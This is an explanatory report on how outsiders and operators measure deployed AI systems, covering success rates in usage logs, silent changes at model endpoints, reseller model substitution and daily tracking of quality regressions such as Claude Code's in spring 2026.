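Selection can also lower the apparent success rate. Some people do the easy work themselves and bring the system only the tasks they couldn't do. If someone retries a failed request in several new conversations and it keeps failing, each attempt adds another failure to the records.

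Controlled studies avoid these problems by assigning the tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent attempted every task, so the study can compare agents on identical work, which usage logs almost never allow.

### What counts as success

The definition of success can matter more than any of these differences. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model classified each transcript by whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. For *verified* success, the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change to the project's code) or the user's explicit confirmation.

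In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89%, so a company could report either number from the same records.

Verified success is harder to inflate, but it misses good work that leaves no evidence. If someone gets a useful answer and closes the window, the session doesn't count as a success. Managers had the highest verified success of any occupation, and Anthropic suggests they may simply be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for.

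*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tested models on assigned coding tasks with a simulated user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks when the simulated user was neutral. When it behaved like a fussy expert, GPT-5.5 solved 25.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. These rates are far below 89%. They are close to the verified rate, but that similarity means little because *SWE-INTERACT* counts solved tasks, while verified success also depends on what the user happened to test, save or say.

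Public data let researchers compare a model judge's ratings with what developers kept. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The judge rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100, but only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits. Users objected to or interrupted the agent's work in about half of all turns.

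The judge was probably not the main cause of this contrast, because human annotators gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 sessions. A session can end successfully even if the agent wrote a lot of code that nobody kept. Survival is also an imperfect measure. It rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, but Baumann and colleagues note that those users may have checked the code less carefully.

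### Failures that leave no complaint

Users often say nothing when an answer is wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting their conversations be published. Using Claude Opus 4.6 to detect failures, they found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

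The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ended abruptly. Users also accepted confident wrong answers, or received plausible answers to questions they hadn't asked. A company that relies on complaints to find failures would miss most of these.

But a user's silence doesn't always indicate a failure, because satisfied users also leave without comment. In the sample, 63% of conversations had only one user message. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When four newer models answered 2,000 of the same prompts, failures were much less common, although most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the four models.

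A judge from the same company as the system may share its blind spots. If one Claude model confidently states something false, another may judge it correct. Potts and Sudhof compared Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. Both models worked from the same short summary of warning signs instead of the conversation itself, and they agreed 94% of the time on whether a failure had occurred and whether it was visible. When each read only the transcript, agreement fell to 86%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The higher agreement may therefore come partly from the shared summary, and two judges that agree can both be wrong.

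Other failures never enter the data. The *SWE-chat* logs link sessions to commits, so a developer who gives up before saving any work may leave nothing to collect. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. If a share *a* of all sessions went unrecorded and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be:

true average = (1 − a) × 73.2

The observed average of 73.2 would fall to 65.9 if 10% of sessions were missing, and to 51.2 if 30% were. Nobody knows what share is actually missing. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, which do include unsuccessful sessions, beginners were more likely to give up. Of their sessions that ran into trouble, 19% ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

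### Changes over time

Recorded success rates can rise because people get better at using a system. PPC Land reports that, in the March edition of the Economic Index, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and purpose. An influx of new customers could therefore lower a service's success rate even if the service hasn't changed.

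Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from the company's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The model, the product and the staff's experience could all have changed over those months, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

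The same study illustrates why records of use are a poor guide to the limits of what a model can do. Even at the 99.9th percentile, Claude Code worked for only about 42 minutes before it stopped or someone interrupted it. This figure can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons. But the longest stretches of work grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were not yet asking for everything the models could do.

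The measuring method changes too. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling because long agent sessions had become much more common. It also found that Opus, its most capable family of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. A product's overall success rate can therefore change when customers switch models, even if the models themselves stay the same.

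### Turning complaints into tests

Operators can avoid some of these problems by using records to decide what to test. *GRAFITE* (Lee, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system of the same name that does this with complaints. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, an expert decides whether the answer reveals a recurring fault. If so, the expert records an *issue* and writes several tests for it, each with a prompt, scoring instructions and, where possible, a reference answer. A panel of language models marks every answer 0 or 1, and the test passes if the average exceeds 0.5. A person can overrule the panel. The operator then runs the same tests on each new version.

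In a demonstration with 110 tests on 20 issues, Llama 4 Maverick passed more tests overall than the older Llama 3.3 70B. On reasoning, however, it passed only two of six tests, while the older model passed five. That gap of three tests could easily be due to chance, and Llama 3.3 was also one of the three judges. The published overall pass rates, 63.2% and 57.9%, don't match the results by subject, which imply about 57% and 48%.

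Tests built from past failures can also make an unchanged system appear to improve. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each request correctly. From 1,000 requests, an operator would collect about 200 failures, and the same model would pass about 160 of them on a second try. The effect is smaller if the model tends to fail the same requests each time. The operator has to rerun the old version alongside the new one to tell whether a repair worked or the new version passed by chance. And tests built from user complaints will miss most of the failures that users don't notice.

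For agents, an operator can record whole sessions and send the same requests to a new release. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) found that replayed sessions stayed within 1.18 times the recorded input tokens at the 95th percentile, while agents that started the tasks afresh used up to 4.98 times as many. Replay therefore suits comparisons of speed and load. Because it reuses recorded tool results, the operator still needs live runs to see whether the agent would finish the job.

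### Comparing models through support cases

Google Cloud has compared language models without reading any conversations. *Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (Zhang, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used more than 33,000 customer-support cases about seven model families over 26 months. The researchers could not see the text of the cases, only details such as the type of fault, priority, response time and whether support staff passed the case to engineers. For each model and month, they condensed 75 such features into a short list of numbers, an "operational fingerprint". Models with similar fingerprints should cause similar work for support staff.

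To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid one model at a time and predicted its support record from the models with the closest fingerprints. The predictions explained about 81% of the variation in the rate of bug reports but only 3% of the variation in how often staff passed cases to engineers. Most cases were routine requests for higher usage limits, which rarely go to engineers. When they removed these requests, leaving 5,534 cases, the figure for cases passed to engineers rose to 59% and the figure for bug reports fell to 44%.

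A fingerprint can help a company plan its support staff or notice that a service has started causing different problems. It is weak evidence of what the model can do, since a very capable model may attract more customers and therefore more requests for higher limits. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that it captures operational similarity, not capability.

### What outsiders can check

For its January study, Anthropic published aggregate data and the full instructions it gave to its classifiers. Outsiders can redo calculations from the totals and try the instructions on other conversations, but without the original transcripts they can't check how often the classifiers were wrong or on which conversations. Google's support data are also closed.

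*SWE-chat*, WildChat, and Potts and Sudhof's code and annotations are open to inspection. An independent researcher can read a conversation that a model classified as successful and dispute that classification. GRAFITE's code is public, with one sample test for each issue. Gretz and colleagues released 10,056 full agent sessions from benchmark tasks, but left recording full customer sessions to future work because it generally requires consent.

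The public records of real use come from people who agreed to share them, and the developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters working on open-source projects. Company logs cover a far broader population but have to stay private. Outsiders can still test a provider's method on the public data. For example, they could apply Anthropic's published question about success to *SWE-chat* sessions and check how often developers discarded the code from sessions rated successful.

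## How can an outsider detect that the served model has changed?

Someone with no access to a provider's records can still send requests to its *endpoint*, the address at which it serves a model to other software, and study the answers. The provider may retrain or replace the model behind that address, rewrite its standing instructions or move it to different hardware. It may also *quantise* the model, or store its numbers at lower precision to save memory and money. A *silent change* is one the provider doesn't tell its users about.

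Some changes are accidents that the provider itself may miss. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give two examples from 2025. xAI's Grok ran with altered instructions three times on the social network X, because of rogue employees or bad updates. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Silent changes also weaken outside oversight because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes, the model described in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

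### What counts as a change

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but small numerical differences between servers can still change the result. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries at temperature zero to commercial services and to their own copies of two small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). The outputs never matched exactly.

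Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare distributions of answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that one endpoint gives answer *y* to request *x*, and Q(y | x) the probability that another does. The hypothesis under test is:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every request *x* in the test and every answer *y*

The two endpoints may belong to different companies, or one may be the auditor's own copy of the published weights. To look for changes over time, an outsider compares the same endpoint on two dates.

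The auditor collects answers from both and calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the distributions were the same. This probability is the *p-value*, and the auditor reports a change if it falls below a chosen *significance level*, such as 5%. The significance level is also the rate of false alarms the auditor accepts. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference.

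### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' main test needs only the text of the answers. In their simulations, they sent 25 prompts to each model about ten times and asked it to continue a passage from Wikipedia. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the models is then:

D = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

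Suppose two answers from the first model match in 10 positions on average, two from the second match in 12, and an answer from the first matches an answer from the second in 9. The distance is 10 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 4. To find out whether 4 is large, the auditor can use a *permutation test*, which involves pooling all the answers, dividing them at random into two groups many times, and recalculating the distance each time. If 1% of the random divisions give a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.01.

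At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. It also detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Cai and colleagues had less success detecting quantisation, with power staying below 20% for the smaller models they tested.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the published weights at two standard levels of precision and found that 11 differed from both. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and it states that no provider saw the results before publication.

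### Ranking answers against a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the auditor's own copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and many from the local copy, then scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. The score is the average logarithm of the tokens' ranks in the local copy's predictions, so a token ranked first adds zero and lower-ranked tokens add more.

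The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If it scores higher than 62 of 100 local answers, its rank is 0.62, with ties broken at random. When the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank. With four prompts, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because the endpoint's answers are all more unexpected than a typical local answer. A real test needs more than four prompts to tell a shift from chance.

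Zhu and colleagues report that their test has higher statistical power than model equality testing for the same number of requests in all their settings, including quantisation, hidden instructions, extra training and replacement by another model. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a provider would find it hard to pick out the audit. But the test needs a trusted local copy of the model for comparison, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, not on GPT or Claude.

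### Tracking log probabilities

Text is a wasteful source of evidence, because an answer shows which token the model chose but not how probable the alternatives were. Some endpoints also return the *log probabilities* of the likeliest tokens, the natural logarithms of their probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to watch an endpoint with very short requests:

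1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the top few candidates (typically 5 to 20).
2. Repeat this *N* times in each of two periods, since the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
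5. Run a permutation test on the pooled responses.

The statistic in step 4 is:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token *i*'s average log probabilities in the two periods. The following values are invented, with two tokens and four requests in each period:

| Token | First period | Average | Second period | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
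| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. At a significance level of 5%, the auditor would conclude that the endpoint had changed, even though "Hello" is still the most likely answer and its probability has only fallen from about 61% to 55%.

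Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The alterations included extra training, adding random noise to the weights, and deleting some weights. They compared the method with model equality testing and with repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a knowledge benchmark. They scored each approach by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

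| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the advantage over algebra questions is mainly lower cost. The costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices, and $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a comparison that needs ten new responses takes ten hours.

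### Suspected changes at real endpoints

With costs this low, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A 5% significance level would produce over 400 false alarms per endpoint in a year of hourly tests, so they had to use a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they would not have reported the invented change with S = 0.15.

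The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, but about three-quarters of the monitoring time was spent on providers that mainly serve such models.

Nobody has confirmed what happened in these cases. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Without a record of the real changes, the researchers can't tell how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes they missed.

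Most endpoints don't allow this kind of monitoring. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict requests for short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own service.

A later method from the same group (Chauvin et al., 2026) needs only the output text. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always gives the same first token, even after a small change to the model. With a border input, the first token varies between requests, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

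An auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Chauvin and colleagues then used five such prompts, sending each one three times per check. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three requests will return the same token a quarter of the time by chance. The probability of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so it is good evidence of a change if each of the five suddenly gets the same answer all three times.

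In tests on small models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial endpoints, it detected lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method requires finding new prompts for each model, and perhaps after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

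### Resold access

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which forwards, or claims to forward, their requests to the developer. A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing on three unofficial resellers. At one, answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. A reseller that passes the test may still be substituting models, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

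*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a cheaper audit, tested under controlled conditions but not on resellers in business. The method relies on models having distinct favourites when asked to choose at random from a list of numbers, letters or colours. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts of each answer with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

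Each question gives a p-value from a standard chi-squared test. Miao and colleagues combine the five in a way that gives most weight to the strongest evidence:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A substitution that shows up on only one question can still trigger a rejection.

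The experiment used 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and covered all 240 substitutions in which one model was advertised and another supplied the answers. In a closer study of four advertised models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But honest endpoints have only one-sixteenth of the weight in this average, so a 5% false alarm rate would lower it by just 0.3 points.

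Changed settings can also make an honest reseller fail an audit. Miao and colleagues kept the advertised model but added instructions or altered other settings. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits, even when the change was as small as asking for answers in a particular data format. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under the largest changes, such as an instruction to always pick the first option. A rejection is therefore evidence that the service differs from the official one, but the reseller may still be using the right model.

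If the auditor has stored answers from the likely substitutes, the same counts can help identify which one a reseller uses and estimate how often. Suppose 7 makes up 60% of the official model's answers, 20% of the substitute's and 50% of the reseller's. The reseller sending a quarter of its requests to the substitute would explain this. In simulations, the typical error in such estimates was at most about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and below 2 points with 500.

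### A public monitor

Customers may not want to run these tests themselves. Project Vail's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* announces a public website that monitors leading models at several kinds of provider, including their developers, large cloud companies, specialist hosting firms and services that route requests between them. It tracks three properties:

- *Identity* is whether the endpoint serves the model it claims to serve.
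- *Stability* is whether the model's behaviour at that endpoint stays the same over time.
- *Fidelity* is whether the behaviour matches that of the developer's reference version.

An endpoint can be stable without being faithful, for instance if it has served the same heavily quantised version since it opened. Project Vail argues that outsiders should measure all three, because providers shouldn't grade their own work. It describes the site as an early map of the field and "not a report card". The announcement contains no results or error rates, so customers can't use it to judge how reliable the monitor's alarms are.

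### Dishonest providers and stronger assurances

All these tests assume that the provider treats audit requests like any others. A provider that recognises an audit can handle it differently, and one that substitutes a cheaper model only some of the time is harder to catch. Providers can also withhold information such as log probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to outsiders works reliably against a determined provider. Honest providers have less reason to evade the tests, so the tests remain useful for finding their accidental changes and undisclosed updates.

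Stronger assurances need the provider's cooperation. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that can produce a signed record of the software and model weights running inside it. In a test with a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to publish enough about its software and weights for outsiders to check the record. A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, but Chauvin and colleagues note that generating the proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. A much simpler option is for the provider to announce changes, although customers would still need tests to check that the announcements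 were complete.

### Different, but better or worse?

None of these methods measures whether capability rose or fell. Log probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which may have no effect that users would notice. A large difference in output isn't a reliable sign of damage either. On a set of programming problems, the distance Gao and colleagues measured between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap between them. That relationship doesn't show which endpoint was more accurate.

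Customers often suspect that quantisation makes models worse. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with a version quantised to 8-bit precision. The 8-bit version scored slightly lower than the original on MMLU (77.8% against 78.2%) but higher on graduate-level science questions (33.2% against 29.6%). A sensitive test might well detect the difference between the two versions, but a customer couldn't use it to decide which one is better for a particular job.

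The cheapest tests can also miss important changes. A provider might make a model stop earlier when demand is high, and Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave the first token unchanged, though they consider such changes rare. But a lower limit on reasoning could also leave it unchanged, as could a change in how an agent product condenses its earlier work, which the one-letter prompt never triggers. An operator who relies on a long-running agent would therefore have to repeat capability tests from time to time, even if the cheaper tests never detected a change.

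## How can anyone tell whether a deployed system has become better or worse?

The direct way to tell is to give the system the same tasks before and after a suspected change and compare its success rates. This takes far more resources than checking a few tokens of output. The results are also easy to misread, because a score can fall when a system answers differently but is no less able, and scores vary by chance from day to day.

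### The prime-number dispute

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse took this as proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that the test showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The test used only prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, they concluded that neither version was working out the answer. The March version tended to call any number prime, and the June version tended to call any number composite. On a test made up only of primes, a system that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can tell primes from composites.

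A programming test in the same study had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the number test with equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between March and June. A system that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the June score fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, but the March score is too high for it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou traced part of the fall to the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might have restored the accuracy, so even the second test doesn't show that the model had lost the skill. But a company that kept sending the same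 prompt would have got worse answers in June.

### Everyday tasks, once a day

Measuring a score on only two dates can't show whether it was already fluctuating before the suspected change, so several groups test deployed systems every day. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes just over 100 short tests in 11 suites, including naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word and finding a route on a transit map. Each model gets one attempt at each test, without tools, and its answer must match the expected text exactly. A complete run across 16 models costs less than $50 and takes up to an hour.

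From 17 to 31 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Sol was ahead on 17 August, and GPT-5.5 was ahead on 23 and 26 August. No model's score rose or fell steadily. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the daily changes may reflect models getting better and worse after release.

One run a day can't support that conclusion. If an unchanged system had a 73% chance of passing each of 100 tests, its score would fall within about 9 points of 73% on 95% of days. Two systems one point apart would often swap ranks. The real variation may be smaller because the tests are the same every day, and running the whole set several times in one day would measure it. If those scores vary as much as scores from different days, the daily differences are not evidence that the system has changed.

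Some of the August results look very much like chance. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the four text suites because they can't process images, and an average over fewer tests varies more. Eleven models were also due to run daily, which gives 154 comparisons between neighbouring days. At a 5% significance level, about eight of these would look significant even if nothing had changed. The eleven didn't include Sol and GPT-5.5 because testing them every day would have exceeded the budget.

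In a July trial, Sol reached a record score of almost 75% on 26 July and did slightly worse the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the dip. The evidence is weak, because a noisy score usually falls after a record high and the announcement doesn't establish that OpenAI made the change between those two runs.

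The exact-match rule also brings back the problem from 2023. Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the ciphers, while Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, scored 73%. Anthropic's models often added reasoning to their answers despite instructions not to, and GardenBench marks such answers wrong even if they contain the right word. This may well explain Fable's low score. If an update made a model slightly wordier, its score could fall sharply even if it decoded ciphers just as well as before.

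### Fifty programming tasks a day

MarginLab, an independent tracker, tests a whole product by running Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab always uses the latest release and the strongest model available in it. The test can therefore detect faults in either the scaffold or the model, but can't distinguish between them.

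At the end of January 2026, MarginLab reported a baseline success rate of 58% and a rate of 54% over the past month, based on 655 runs. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, the person who posted the tracker called the fall statistically significant. Whether the fall was significant depends on how MarginLab treats the baseline.

If each run is an independent trial with success rate *p*, the 95% margin of error on the average of *n* runs is:

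margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* at 58%, the margin of error is about 14 points for 50 runs and about 3.8 points for 655 runs. A four-point fall is just outside the smaller margin, but this assumes the 58% baseline is exact. If the baseline also comes from 655 runs, it has its own error, and the margin for the difference is √2 times as large, about 5.3 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

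| Runs | Margin if the baseline is exact | Margin if the baseline has equally many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | ±13.7 points | ±19.3 points |
| 350 (one week) | ±5.2 points | ±7.3 points |
| 655 (the January result) | ±3.8 points | ±5.3 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | ±2.6 points | ±3.7 points |

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's later thresholds as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These are close to the values in the middle column, so MarginLab still seems to treat its baseline as exact.

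A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the system is unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 58% to 54%, an evaluator would need about 2,400 runs before the change and another 2,400 after it. At 50 runs a day, each set would take 48 days.

In the same discussion, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times each per day. In a comment copied on analog-hackernews, someone who appears to be the tracker's maker agreed that the daily results were "not super useful" and said 50 daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, five runs of each of the 300 tasks would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

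A member of the Claude Code team wrote, in a comment copied on hn-feeds, that a fault entered the harness on 26 January and that the team removed it on 28 January. Unless the fault was severe, it could explain only part of the four-point fall in the month's average success rate. If it affected all 150 runs on those three days, it would have had to lower their success rate by about 17 points to cause the whole fall.

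### Reused tasks and repeated checks

The margins above assume that every run has the same chance of success. MarginLab reuses its tasks, and those that the agent nearly always or almost never solves add little day-to-day noise. For a fixed set of tasks, where task *i* has success rate pᵢ, the variance of one day's score is:

variance = (1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose Claude Code always solves 24 of the 50 tasks, never solves 16, and solves the other 10 half the time. Its average is still 58%, but only those 10 tasks can vary, so the daily margin shrinks from about 14 points to 6. The 655 runs in January amount to about 13 per task. Even with a baseline of the same length, the margin for the difference would be about 2.4 points, so a four-point fall would be good evidence of a change.

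An overloaded server can add to the noise by spoiling many runs on the same day, so the runs aren't independent. A smaller margin also applies only to those 50 tasks. A fall in the success rate might come from two or three of them and not affect most other programming work. An evaluator who keeps the results for each task can check this and measure how much each task varies, but the overall success rate doesn't show either.

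Daily checks also raise false alarms, about 18 a year at a 5% significance level. AI Stupid Level, a public tracking site, reduces this problem with a *change-point test*, which adds up small shortfalls over time instead of judging each day alone. Suppose the usual score is 58 and the test subtracts one point from each shortfall. Scores of 55, 54 and 56 then add 2, 3 and 1 to a running total. A single bad day has limited effect, but a lasting decline keeps raising the total until it triggers an alarm. The test needs ten days of results before it starts. To catch sudden collapses, the site also tests models with two fixed questions every hour.

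Some apparent declines are caused by the test rather than the model. *Did They Nerf Claude?* gives Claude models 50 science questions twice a day through an ordinary subscription. It removed 21 results because usage limits or server failures had cut runs short, and six more because the runs had used 200 questions instead of 50. In April 2026, BridgeBench, another public benchmark, appeared to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), the two runs behind the claim used different sets of tasks, and scores on the tasks they shared were similar.

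Users' impressions are just as unreliable. One developer in the Hacker News discussion said regular users of his product always believe the model is getting worse. He had sometimes announced an improvement before it reached the live service, and users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. He also thought people fail to notice that their tasks have become harder, since a program they have worked on for another month is larger and more difficult to change.

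### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code was getting worse, and they were right. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, which also affected Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents.

| Change | Start | End | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
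| Bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes altered a model's weights. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so an outsider monitoring it would have seen nothing wrong.

When Anthropic added Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort level to high. Some users waited so long for the model to finish thinking that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company reversed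 the change. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but it misjudged how much that loss would matter to users.

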